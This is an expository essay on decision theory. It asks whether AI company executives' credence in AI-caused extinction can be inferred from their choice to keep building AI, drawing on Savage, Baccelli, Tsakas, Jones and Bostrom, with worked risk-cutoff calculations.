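Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter, using the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill. Decision theorists have retold the case ever since. The economist Jacques Drèze published the letter in a 1987 book as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

In Baccelli's version, Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks of her chances by offering him bets. Mr Smith might rather win $100 if she lives than if she dies, even if he thinks she will probably die, because he could enjoy the money with her and would have little use for it alone. The decision theorist would then wrongly tell Mrs Smith that her husband thinks she will probably live.

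Savage agreed that the difficulty was serious and said he was prepared to live with it until something better came along. He also tried to keep the assumption by broadening what counts as a consequence. He suggested imagining that Mr Smith's wife dies medically and yet returns to him in good health. If such combinations are allowed, "enjoying $100 with a healthy wife" can occur in either state and has the same value in both, but nobody can offer Mr Smith a bet that delivers this consequence if the operation fails.

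Baccelli considers four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In each, *x* dollars have a utility of *x* if she lives.

| If she dies, Mr Smith is ... | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | His credence that she will die | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
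| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Devastated | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | 0 |

The cautious husband violates P4, like the life-insurance customer. The ascetic husband wants to give up worldly goods if his wife dies, so he would rather not receive a prize in that event, which violates P3. In both cases an observer can tell from the choices that something is wrong. The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the decision theorist can derive a probability from their bets, but it does not match what they believe.

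If his wife dies, the downhearted husband carries on with life but enjoys everything half as much. A bet on her survival has a weight of 1/2 × 1, and a bet on her death has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2. The ratio is 2 to 1, so he bets like someone who would enjoy life fully in either case but thinks her chance of dying is only 1/3.

Her death distorts his bets by changing how much the prize would improve his life, not by causing him grief. Suppose that, however miserable her death made him, an extra $100 would still improve his life as much as before. His misery would then lower the value of every bet equally, so it wouldn't affect which one he chose. An executive could therefore consider a catastrophe extremely bad and still bet on it accurately, provided that money would be worth just as much to the executive afterwards.

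### The proof for two states

The general result takes only a few lines of algebra. Take any act that has utility *a* if there is no catastrophe and *b* if there is one. For an executive with credence *p*, its expected utility is:

(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*

Now choose any other credence *q* strictly between 0 and 1. Multiply every utility in the catastrophe state by *p*/*q*, and every utility in the other state by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). With the new credence and the new utilities, the expected utility of the same act is:

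(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] × *a* + *q* × [*p*/*q*] × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*

The *q*s cancel, so the act has the same expected utility as before. Since *a* and *b* could be any numbers, this holds for every act. A person with the new credence and utilities ranks all acts as the original person does, so no choice could ever distinguish the two. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) gives this formula for two states. Baccelli gives the version for any number of states, in which each state has its own multiplier.

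The earlier executive has a credence of 25 percent in catastrophe and payoffs of +1 for success and −2 for catastrophe, so its expected utility of building is 0.75 − 0.50, or +0.25. An observer can describe the same conduct with a credence of 1 percent by multiplying the catastrophe payoff by 0.25/0.01, or 25, and the success payoff by 0.75/0.99, or about 0.758. The payoffs are then about +0.758 for success and −50 for catastrophe, and the expected utility of building is 0.99 × 0.758 − 0.01 × 50, which is again 0.75 − 0.50, or +0.25.

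The same can be done for any credence:

| Credence in catastrophe | Utility of success | Utility of catastrophe | Severity ratio *R* | Expected utility of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +7.5 | −0.556 | 0.074 | +0.25 |
| 50% | +1.5 | −1 | 0.67 | +0.25 |
| 25% | +1 | −2 | 2 | +0.25 |
| 10% | +0.833 | −5 | 6 | +0.25 |
| 1% | +0.758 | −50 | 66 | +0.25 |
| 0.1% | +0.751 | −500 | 666 | +0.25 |

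In every row, success contributes +0.75 to the expected utility and catastrophe contributes −0.50. Choices can reveal these products of probability and payoff. The rows differ by more than the unit of utility. A change of unit, such as converting dollars to cents, would multiply both payoffs by the same number and leave the severity ratio unchanged, but here the ratio runs from less than a tenth to several hundred. The people in the table therefore disagree greatly about how bad human extinction is, as well as about how likely it is.

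The severity ratio *R* multiplied by the odds of catastrophe, *p*/(1 − *p*), stays constant. For a credence of 25 percent, the odds are 1/3 and *R* is 2, which gives 2/3. For a credence of 1 percent, the odds are 1/99 and *R* is 66, which also gives 2/3. A person builds if this number is below 1. The odds are small and *R* is large if the executive doesn't believe in the risk, while the odds are large and *R* is small if the executive believes in it but has other goals.

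Adding options does not help distinguish the readings. If the executive could also build more slowly, that option might be worth +0.6 without a catastrophe and −0.5 with one. At a 25 percent credence in catastrophe, building slowly has an expected utility of 0.45 − 0.125, or +0.325, so the executive prefers it to building at full speed. If the credence is changed to 1 percent and the payoffs are rescaled to +0.455 and −12.5, the expected utility is still +0.325. Both versions of the executive would call for the industry to slow down, and they would appear to have the same reason.

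Watching how the executive responds to news does not separate the readings either. Suppose a laboratory result is twice as likely if building leads to catastrophe as it is if building is safe. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, the result doubles the odds of catastrophe. The executive who started at 25 percent now puts the probability at 40 percent, which makes building worse than stopping. The executive who started at 1 percent now puts it at only about 2 percent, but that is above this executive's risk cutoff of 1.5 percent, so both stop. Karni and Schmeidler prove the general point that rival probability distributions which fit the same preferences still fit them after Bayesian updating.

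So a dramatic change of course would not reveal how worried an executive was before it. If a company halted its research after an alarming experiment, its leaders might have only just begun to believe their own warnings, as critics might say, but they might just as well have believed them all along and received just enough new evidence to change their decision. Their reaction could still show how strongly the experiment counted as evidence for them.

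Ramsey's method for inferring probabilities from choices relies on an assumption that choices cannot establish. He wanted to begin with an "ethically neutral" event, meaning one that the person does not care about either way, such as the fall of a coin. If the person is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, or the reverse, Ramsey inferred that they give heads a probability of one half. Baccelli points out that this follows only if the prizes are worth the same on heads as on tails. The person would make the same choices if they believed that heads had a probability of 1/3 and got twice as much value from everything that happens on heads. Common sense can rule this out for a coin, but hardly anyone is neutral about human extinction, so there common sense counts against the assumption.

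The proof also relies on the expected-utility rule. Economists have other models of choice, designed for people who avoid unknown odds or give extra weight to bad outcomes, and most researchers assumed that these models face the same problem. Baccelli disputed this in a 2019 paper, arguing that, under certain assumptions, some of them leave less room to trade probability against utility. He still thinks the problem of inferring beliefs from behaviour is more complex than his colleagues supposed and no less embarrassing. To exploit the difference, an observer would first have to show that an executive violates expected utility in the way one of those models describes.

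### Which outcomes count as constant

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the "unique" probability in Savage's theorem depends on which outcomes the theorist treats as constant. They used an example with two currencies, which Baccelli adapts.

Suppose a pound is worth one dollar in state A and two dollars in state B. A trader is indifferent between receiving $100 in state A and $100 in state B. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both states will conclude that the trader thinks A and B are equally likely.

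Another observer offers bets in pounds. £100 buys $100 in state A and $200 in state B, so the trader is indifferent between £100 in state B and £200 in state A. If a pound has the same utility in both states, the trader must think B is twice as likely as A, and so assign B a probability of 2/3.

Both observers have applied Savage's method correctly to the same person. The trader satisfies the postulates in both dollars and pounds, and each currency gives its own state-independent utility function and its own unique probability. Because the exchange rate varies, at most one currency can have a constant value, and possibly neither does. Nothing in the trader's choices shows which currency to use.

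The error can be large when people would survive the catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI will cause society to collapse, leaving survivors who could still collect on bets. After a collapse, a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to the executive as it would be otherwise, and a crate of tinned food would be worth four times as much. The executive's small bets in dollars would weigh collapse at 0.25 × 0.1 against 0.75 × 1 for no collapse, so an observer who ignored the change in the dollar's value would infer a credence of about 3 percent. With bets in tinned food, the weights would be 0.25 × 4 and 0.75 × 1, and the same method would give about 57 percent. A journalist could therefore report that the executive privately dismisses the danger or is close to panic, depending on which bets the journalist saw.

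Tsakas separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some state-independent utility function fits a person's choices, which an observer can test by checking the choices against the axioms. The second is that this function is the person's actual utility function, which traditional choice data cannot test. Tsakas assumes here that the person has an actual belief and an actual utility function to discover. The downhearted Mr Smith's choices pass the test because they fit a function that values money equally in both states, although he does not value it equally. An observer who looked for inconsistencies in his choices would find none.

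Researchers who pay people to give accurate forecasts inherit the problem. They typically use a scoring rule, which pays more the closer the forecast is to what happens. If *r* is the forecast probability of an event, a common rule deducts (1 − *r*)² from the payment if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. A person whose money is worth the same either way does best by reporting their real credence. But if money is worth *k* times as much when the event happens, the best report is:

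*r* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 25 percent and *k* at 0.1, the best report is about 3 percent, the same as in the dollar bets. Tsakas explains that the two match because a scoring rule is a menu of acts and a forecast is a choice from that menu. Paying the executive for an honest answer therefore makes the answer another choice, with the same ambiguity.

For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. Karni and Schmeidler want to keep results in finance that refer to probabilities, such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a risk-averse investor will buy at least a little of a risky asset if its expected return is positive. They define a probability by choosing the units of utility so that, at the investor's present wealth, one more dollar is worth the same in every state. This probability correctly predicts whether the investor will buy, but they warn that it may not represent the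 investor's beliefs.

The same is true of executives. Anyone who only wants to predict whether a company will keep building can use any row of the table above, since all the rows predict the same conduct. But governments and the public also consult executives as experts, much as Mrs Smith consulted her husband, because the people who build frontier AI may know something about its dangers. For that purpose only the executive's credence matters, and a correct prediction is not evidence that the observer has identified that credence.

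### Extinction as a null event

Human extinction is the extreme case of the problem. Savage called an event null if a person is indifferent to every change in what they would receive in that event, and his theorem gives every null event a probability of zero. This is reasonable when the person thinks the event is impossible, because they have no reason to care what they would receive in it. But it is wrong for Mr Smith, who thinks his wife has an even chance of dying and would not care what happened to him if she died. He will never give up a cent to improve his winnings in the event of her death, so Savage's theorem assigns her death a probability of zero.

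Baccelli also describes a political expert who believes that a candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster for her country that she would not care about any money she won if it happened. A foreigner who watches her bets will see her put everything on his losing and wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose. Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the person gives it zero probability and "conatively null" if the person does not value any difference in payoffs there, and the person's choices are the same in both cases.

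Baccelli's examples are about a bereavement and an election, but the theory applies directly to human extinction if no prize has any value afterward. An executive offered a choice between $1 billion if AI has killed everyone by 2040 and $1 if it has not will take the $1 bet, whether they expect extinction or find the idea absurd. Raising the $1 billion prize would not change this, because the winner could not use the money. In the scoring-rule formula, *k* is zero, so the best forecast is 0 percent for any credence short of certainty.

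A person might still care which bet had paid off if they valued something that would outlast humanity, such as the survival of wild animals or of the AI systems themselves. The timing of the payment also matters. Someone could borrow money now and promise to repay it with interest only if humanity survives. The borrower can spend the money before any extinction, so the loan is worth something even if humanity then dies out. But the loan's terms reveal only the product of how likely the borrower thinks extinction is and how much they would value the spending if it were coming.

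Unlike a monetary bet, the decision to build can affect whether people die, so anyone who cares about those deaths does not treat the catastrophe state as null. Suppose an executive would build for a large enough benefit but not for a trivial one. Someone with zero credence in catastrophe would build for any benefit, so this executive's credence must be above zero. According to Baccelli, the only secure conclusion from preferences is that a person who cares what they receive in an event gives that event some probability. The executive's credence could still be 25 percent, 1 percent, or one in a million.

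Even if an observer assumes state-independent utility, meaning that each outcome has the same value in every state, they cannot infer the executive's beliefs from the choice to build. The assumption helps when an observer can compare the same outcome in different states, as when $100 can be received whether Mrs Smith lives or dies. In the choice between building and stopping, extinction occurs only in the catastrophe state and success only in the other, so the observer still cannot tell how bad the executive considers extinction compared with success, or how likely the executive thinks it is.

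Savage's method can connect the two states only if the executive ranks acts that no one could perform. One such act would cause extinction by building AI in the state where building AI is safe. Another would let the executive enjoy a fortune after everyone, including the executive, has died. Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls such acts "incoherent" because they assign a state a consequence that contradicts the state's own description. He examines three ways of dealing with them and finds each unsatisfactory because it limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs. Savage could ask Mr Smith to imagine his dead wife restored to health, but no experimenter could observe him choosing that outcome.

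## What credence follows if executives care about themselves or about people alive today

To infer an executive's credence from the decision to build, an observer has to assume something about the executive's values. A natural starting assumption is that executives want what most people want, to be better off and live longer, either for themselves alone or for everyone now alive. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each calculated how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for these benefits. Each calculation gives a maximum acceptable risk, so if an executive with those values builds, an observer can infer that the executive's credence in extinction is no higher than that maximum.

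Depending on the details, that cutoff can be anything from a few thousandths of one percent to 97 percent.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*), Stanford growth economist Jones imagines a society deciding whether to adopt an advanced AI. If all goes well, consumption per person will grow by 10 percent a year instead of the usual 2 percent. But there is a one-off chance that the AI kills everyone as soon as society adopts it.

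To weigh the two sides, Jones needs to know how much people value extra consumption and how much they value being alive. He uses a standard utility function in economics, known as constant relative risk aversion. Being dead has a utility of zero, and a year of life with consumption *c* has the utility:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

The number γ (gamma) is the person's risk aversion, which determines how fast extra consumption loses value as the person consumes more. With γ = 1, or log utility, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of utility whether they are rich or poor. With γ = 2, doubling it adds half as much utility for someone who starts with twice the consumption.

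The constant *ū* determines how good it is simply to be alive. Jones sets it from estimates of the value of a statistical life, which for a 40-year-old American is typically about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Since the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones writes this ratio as:

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

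Here *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar, so *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life measured in years of the person's own consumption. For the average American, *v* is 6.

If *c* = 1 stands for average American consumption today, the utility of a year is 6 + log *c* when γ is 1, 7 − 1/*c* when γ is 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) when γ is 3. The three formulas agree at the average and then diverge:

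| Consumption, compared with today's average | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 55 times as much | 10.0 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, while death would take away all 6. Someone with these preferences has little reason to gamble their life for money, whereas someone with log utility always has more to gain from extra consumption.

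Jones then adds up utility over the whole future. He assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, and he discounts later years by another 1 percent a year, so the combined rate is 2 percent. With γ = 2, the totals are:

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

Adopting AI gives a 1 − *p* chance of 341.7 and a *p* chance of zero. This is better than a certain 325 only if *p* is below 1 − 325/341.7, which is 4.9 percent. The general formula is:

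risk cutoff = 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI)

This is the cutoff 1/(1 + *R*) in another form. Catastrophe is 325 worse than stopping and success is 16.7 better, so *R* is 325/16.7, or 19.5, and the cutoff is 1/20.5, which is again 4.9 percent.

Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. For both kinds of growth, he calculates what happens if AI halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His cutoffs are:

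| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Singularity | Singularity and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If the only benefit is 10 percent growth, the cutoff depends heavily on γ, falling from 35 percent to less than 2 percent as γ rises. A singularity changes the cutoff surprisingly little for people with a γ of 2 or 3, because they gain little from unlimited wealth. With a γ of 1 or less, a person would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing, and he notes that much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1.

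Longer lives have a much larger effect on cautious people. With γ = 3, halving the death rate raises the cutoff for 10 percent growth from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A person loses their life whether cancer or AI kills them, so they can trade one risk directly for the other. Additional years of life also lose their value more slowly than additional consumption does.

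If an observer assumes that Musk's γ is 2 and that he hopes only for faster growth, then his decision to build AI implies that his credence in extinction is below 4.9 percent. The 10 to 20 percent that he gave Senator Cruz then cannot be the probability that guides his decisions. If the observer assumes instead that Musk expects AI to halve the death rate, the cutoff is 29 percent, and his answer to Cruz is consistent with building AI. The critic and the defender could therefore agree about Musk's attitude to money and still disagree about whether he believes what he says.

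The value of γ for an AI executive is also uncertain. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research in 2024, Jones said that the entrepreneurs designing AI might tolerate more risk than the average person. In his slides for a 2025 conference talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he wrote beside the result for log utility, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" This is speculation, but if he is right, the cutoff for growth alone is about 35 percent, above every figure Musk has given.

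In the columns for halved mortality, Jones assumes that death rates fall only if society adopts the AI. If ordinary medicine would halve them anyway, then with γ = 2 the utility of stopping would rise from 325 to 438, while success would still be worth 458, and the cutoff would drop from 29 percent to 4.3 percent. Hope for a longer life therefore justifies a large risk only for someone who thinks AI is the only way to get it, or at least by far the quickest.

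Jones did not design the model to infer anyone's beliefs, and according to SIEPR, he cautions that his results do not predict what people will do or prescribe what they should do. Using it to infer an executive's beliefs from their choices requires the extra assumption that the executive chooses as the model's decision-maker would.

### Forty years against 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) leaves consumption aside and compares lengths of life. Bostrom prefers to compare AI to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone alive today will die fairly soon if nothing changes. About 170,000 people die every day.

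Bostrom's simplest model has the same two options as the table, building and stopping. Without superintelligence, the average person now alive has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, it will cure ageing and everyone will have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, which is about 0.07 percent a year in rich countries. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

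If a catastrophe would kill everyone at once, building raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *p* is below about 97 percent. The severity ratio is 40/1,360, or about 0.03, because catastrophe takes away 40 years and success adds 1,360.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which people live for another 60 years instead of 40. The cutoff is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If each year after superintelligence were also twice as good as a year now, the cutoff under his formula would be 67 percent.

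If an executive's cutoff is 97 percent, an observer learns almost nothing from their decision to build. The executive would build whether their credence in extinction was 5 percent or 95 percent, so the decision rules out only near-certainty. A cutoff of 33 percent gives a somewhat more useful bound, though none of the executives' stated figures exceeds it.

The calculation treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40, and Bostrom accepts that few people feel this way. He points out that most would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. To allow for this, he values years of life with the same kind of utility function that Jones uses for consumption, with a γ of 0.26 based on research in health economics. This lowers the cutoff only from 97 to about 93 percent in the simple comparison of 40 and 1,400 years, and from 33 to 26 percent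 for 40 and 60 years. A person with this γ would refuse the coin toss but would still accept a 40 percent chance of death to double their remaining years.

An executive could also hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a human life is complete at around seventy and further years add nothing. If they expected to reach seventy anyway, their cutoff would depend entirely on how much better AI made the years they already expected. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence about how a healthy person of forty compares the next decade with the tenth century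 of their life, and the 97 percent figure depends on that comparison.

Bostrom's inequality shows only that building would increase life expectancy, which does not by itself make the risk acceptable. His analysis covers only people who already exist, leaves future generations for later work, and, he writes, "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But he sometimes writes as if a longer life expectancy were enough to make the risk acceptable. He labels his cutoffs "acceptable AI-risk", and in his abstract he describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

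### Häggström's objection

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easy to defend. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that a calculation about people alive today has a certain result. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first and putting off the one that includes future generations.

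Häggström also objects that the model replaces people's actual preferences with a measure of their well-being. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030, let alone 95 percent, for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what is good for them, and he won't accept such paternalism when everyone's life is at stake. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone built superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

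Unlike the demand for consent, which concerns what an executive has a right to do, the point about preferences affects what we can infer about an executive's beliefs. If Häggström is right about ordinary people, and AI executives are like them, their true cutoffs are far below 97 percent, perhaps below 1 percent. The decision to build would then be strong evidence that they do not believe in the danger.

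But Häggström thinks Amodei differs from ordinary people. He considers Amodei highly motivated to press ahead, "probably more so by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives", and fears that reading Bostrom would encourage him. A person so drawn to glory might well take a gamble that most people would refuse. This gives a reason not to apply the argument for disbelief to Amodei, even though Häggström's view of the public supports that argument.

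### Counting one life or eight billion

It may seem that an executive who cares only about their own life would tolerate far more risk than one who cares about everybody's. In both models the two have exactly the same cutoff, as long as the gains and losses fall on everyone alike. Suppose the executive gives equal weight to *N* people. They build if:

(1 − *p*) × *N* × *U*(with AI) > *N* × *U*(without AI)

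For an egoist *N* is 1, and for someone who cares equally about everyone alive it is about eight billion. In either case *N* appears on both sides and cancels. Eight billion deaths are eight billion times as bad as one, but eight billion people would also enjoy the benefits, so the severity ratio stays the same. Jones makes the same point about his own equations, in which population size scales welfare without affecting the decision.

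In Jones's full model the birth rate does matter, because people born later also count. His 1 percent a year is the discount rate minus the birth rate, so the same figures apply to someone who ignores future births and discounts their own future by 1 percent a year. A person who discounts less has more to lose, and possibly more to gain, because they value their future more.

A purely selfish executive fears their own death, so strictly speaking the cutoff limits their credence that AI will kill them. The same limit applies to extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would kill the executive too. An executive who thinks AI has less than a 5 percent chance of killing them must also think the chance of extinction from AI is below 5 percent.

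So learning that an executive was an egoist, or cared equally about everyone alive, would not by itself change the bound. Caring about a smaller group, such as one's family, also makes little difference. Bostrom considers an elderly person who would prefer superintelligence soon for their own sake but later for the sake of a grandchild, who has time to wait. Young people have parents and grandparents who don't have that time, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel across the population.

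The cancellation implies that, if only the number of deaths matters, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Bostrom likewise allows his probability to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Jones says that many people instinctively disagree, and that following those instincts could lead to lower cutoffs. If an AI were certain to kill 96 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each, every person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so the simple model would count this as an improvement. An executive who would never agree to such a massacre, and who thinks human extinction would be worse still, cares about something that the model leaves out. Their severity ratio is higher, so a decision to build would put a tighter limit on their credence.

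### When the executive has more to gain

AI would not benefit everyone equally. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch "might gain disproportionate profits and glory", and he lists both, along with influence, among the private reasons someone might have for hurrying. When gains are unequal, *N* no longer cancels, so it matters whether an executive is selfish.

In Jones's case with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, *R* is 19.5 and the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Suppose success would be five times as good for a particular executive as for the average person, while death would be equally bad. If the executive is selfish, *R* falls to 3.9 and the cutoff rises to about 20 percent. If the executive cares equally about eight billion people, their own extra benefit barely changes the total and the cutoff stays at 4.9 percent. Critics have the selfish case in mind when they say that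 a few people are gambling with everyone's lives for their own benefit.

Age has a similar effect. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. A selfish person with 40 years left has a cutoff of 33 percent, as in Bostrom's example. With only 20 years left, the person risks 20 years to gain 20, so the cutoff is 50 percent. A younger person with 60 years left has a cutoff of 25 percent. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, old and sick people should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy ones, and that poor people should want it sooner than those who already live well.

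That last comparison complicates the picture of the selfish executive, because the heads of AI companies are not poor.

### A thousand times the average consumption

Jones also has a simpler model, in which society can stop using AI at any time. Each year of use increases consumption by 10 percent but brings a fresh risk of extinction. A person should continue for another year if the chance of losing everything costs less than the growth is worth, which requires:

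annual risk < growth rate/*v*(*c*)

For the average American, *v* is 6 and the limit is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Whatever their γ, this person continues at an annual risk of 1 percent and stops at once at 2 percent. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they value their lives more and extra money less. At an annual risk of 1 percent, a person with log utility would continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a total extinction risk of about one in three. A person with γ = 2 would stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a total risk of 4 percent.

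An executive may already be far richer than either of these people would be when they stopped. Take one who consumes 1,000 times the American average, or $40 million a year. With log utility, *v* is 6 + log 1,000, or 12.9. With γ = 2, it is 7 × 1,000 − 1, or 6,999. If this executive is selfish and goes ahead for one more year of 10 percent growth, the limits on the annual risk they see are:

| Risk aversion | *v* for the average American | Annual risk limit | *v* for the rich executive | Annual risk limit |
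|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 | 1.7% | 12.9 | 0.8% |
| γ = 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 6,999 | 0.0014% |

The last figure is about one in 70,000. If an observer knew that an executive was selfish, had a γ of 2 and wanted AI only for greater consumption, the observer could conclude from the decision to build it that the executive hardly believed in the danger.

Each of those assumptions is doubtful, beginning with γ. A *v* of 6,999 means that the executive values a year of their life at 6,999 times $40 million, or about $280 billion. They would want $280,000 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing a single year. Some people may be that cautious, but it is risky to assume so from a formula that Jones fitted to the average American and that must be extrapolated a thousandfold to reach this executive. The log version gives a more believable $516 for the same risk, and a much looser limit.

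In Jones's one-off decision about 10 percent growth, with γ = 2, selfishness makes a very rich executive more cautious, contrary to the usual idea that it makes executives reckless. A selfish executive who consumes 1,000 times the average has a cutoff of only 0.005 percent, because they already have nearly everything money can buy. If the same executive cared equally about everyone, and everyone else had an average American's consumption, the cutoff would be 4.9 percent, because other people still have a lot to gain from getting richer. Most of the world is poorer than the average American, which would raise the cutoff further.

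Even the selfish executive would accept much more risk if AI would extend their life. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 0.005 percent to 25 percent for the executive with γ = 2, and from 22 to 47 percent with log utility. The executive's wealth makes further consumption almost worthless to them but, if anything, makes each year of life more enjoyable.

Glory can have the same effect. Suppose having launched a successful superintelligence would make each of the executive's remaining years better by a seventh of what a year of life is now worth to them. With γ = 2 and no change in mortality, they would be risking seven units a year to gain one, so their cutoff would be one in eight, or 12.5 percent. An observer might be able to estimate the executive's fortune from public records, but not how much they want to be remembered.

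The most important assumption in both models is therefore how much longer the executive expects people to live if AI succeeds than if the executive stops. If AI would cut the death rate by only a tenth, the rich executive with γ = 2 would have a cutoff of about 5 percent instead of 25. Whether the executive is selfish makes no difference when everyone has the same stakes. γ greatly affects the value of money, but it matters fairly little once the benefits include longer life.

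A critic who wants a tight bound has to show that an executive expects little extra life from AI or does not much want it. This would be difficult with Amodei, because his account of his father's death and his own cancer suggests that he does want extra life. His decision to build AI does not show how many extra years he expects, which is itself one of his beliefs.

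## How discounting and concern for future generations move the answer

Jones and Bostrom both add up benefits that would arrive over decades or centuries, so their cutoffs depend on how much an executive cares about the distant future. Most people would rather have a good thing now than later. Economists call this time preference, or impatience, and measure it with a yearly rate, *r*. Someone with an *r* of 1 percent values a pleasure a year away about 1 percent less than the same pleasure today, and one 30 years away about 26 percent less.

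### Impatience and risk add up

People also discount the future when they doubt that they will live to see it. Imagine an executive who thinks there is a constant risk, *d*, of catastrophe each year. By this executive's lights, humanity has a probability of exp(−*dt*) of surviving for *t* years, where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Impatience shrinks the value of a benefit in year *t* by another factor, exp(−*rt*). If the benefit would be worthless after a catastrophe, its weight in today's decision is:

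exp(−*rt*) × exp(−*dt*) = exp(−(*r* + *d*)*t*)

Saving decisions depend on these weights, so at best they reveal the sum *r* + *d*. This is the old problem of probability multiplied by value, with dates in place of states. If an observer works out that the sum is 5 percent a year, two very different people fit:

| | Impatient executive | Worried executive |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience *r* | 4% | 1% |
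| Yearly risk of catastrophe *d* | 1% | 4% |
| Weight on a benefit in 30 years | 22% | 22% |
| Credence in catastrophe within 30 years | 26% | 70% |

Both would save the same amount, even though one thinks humanity will probably survive the next 30 years and the other thinks it probably won't.

The sum also includes ordinary mortality. As Jones points out, a person's chance of living another *T* years depends only on the total of extinction risk and ordinary mortality. An observer can look up the death rate for a healthy person of the executive's age and subtract it, but can't look up the executive's impatience. The sum still sets an upper limit on *d*. If impatience can't be negative, a total of 5 percent means that *d* is at most 5 percent a year, or at most a 39 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years.

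### Saving, borrowing and giving

To get a figure like 5 percent for *r* + *d*, an observer would have to study how the executive spreads spending over time. If a person has log utility and plans well, their spending grows each year by the return on their savings minus the sum of *r* and *d*. If their investments earn 7 percent after inflation and they plan to spend 2 percent more each year, *r* + *d* is 5 percent. A more impatient or more frightened person would spend more now and accept slower growth later.

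The same logic applies to borrowing. Someone with a steady income whose *r* + *d* is 5 percent gains by borrowing at 3 percent and spending the money at once. The logic also applies to giving, at least for a donor who thinks a dollar does equal good in any year. If the donor's fund earns 4 percent, they should give now when *r* + *d* is above 4 percent and wait when it is below. A rush to give could therefore reflect fear of extinction or a wish to see the results soon.

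The household accounts needed for this calculation are usually private for a real executive, and a single large gift or share sale can have many other causes, such as taxes. Even complete accounts would be hard to interpret, because an executive who expects AI to make them much richer has a reason to spend more today, whatever they think about extinction.

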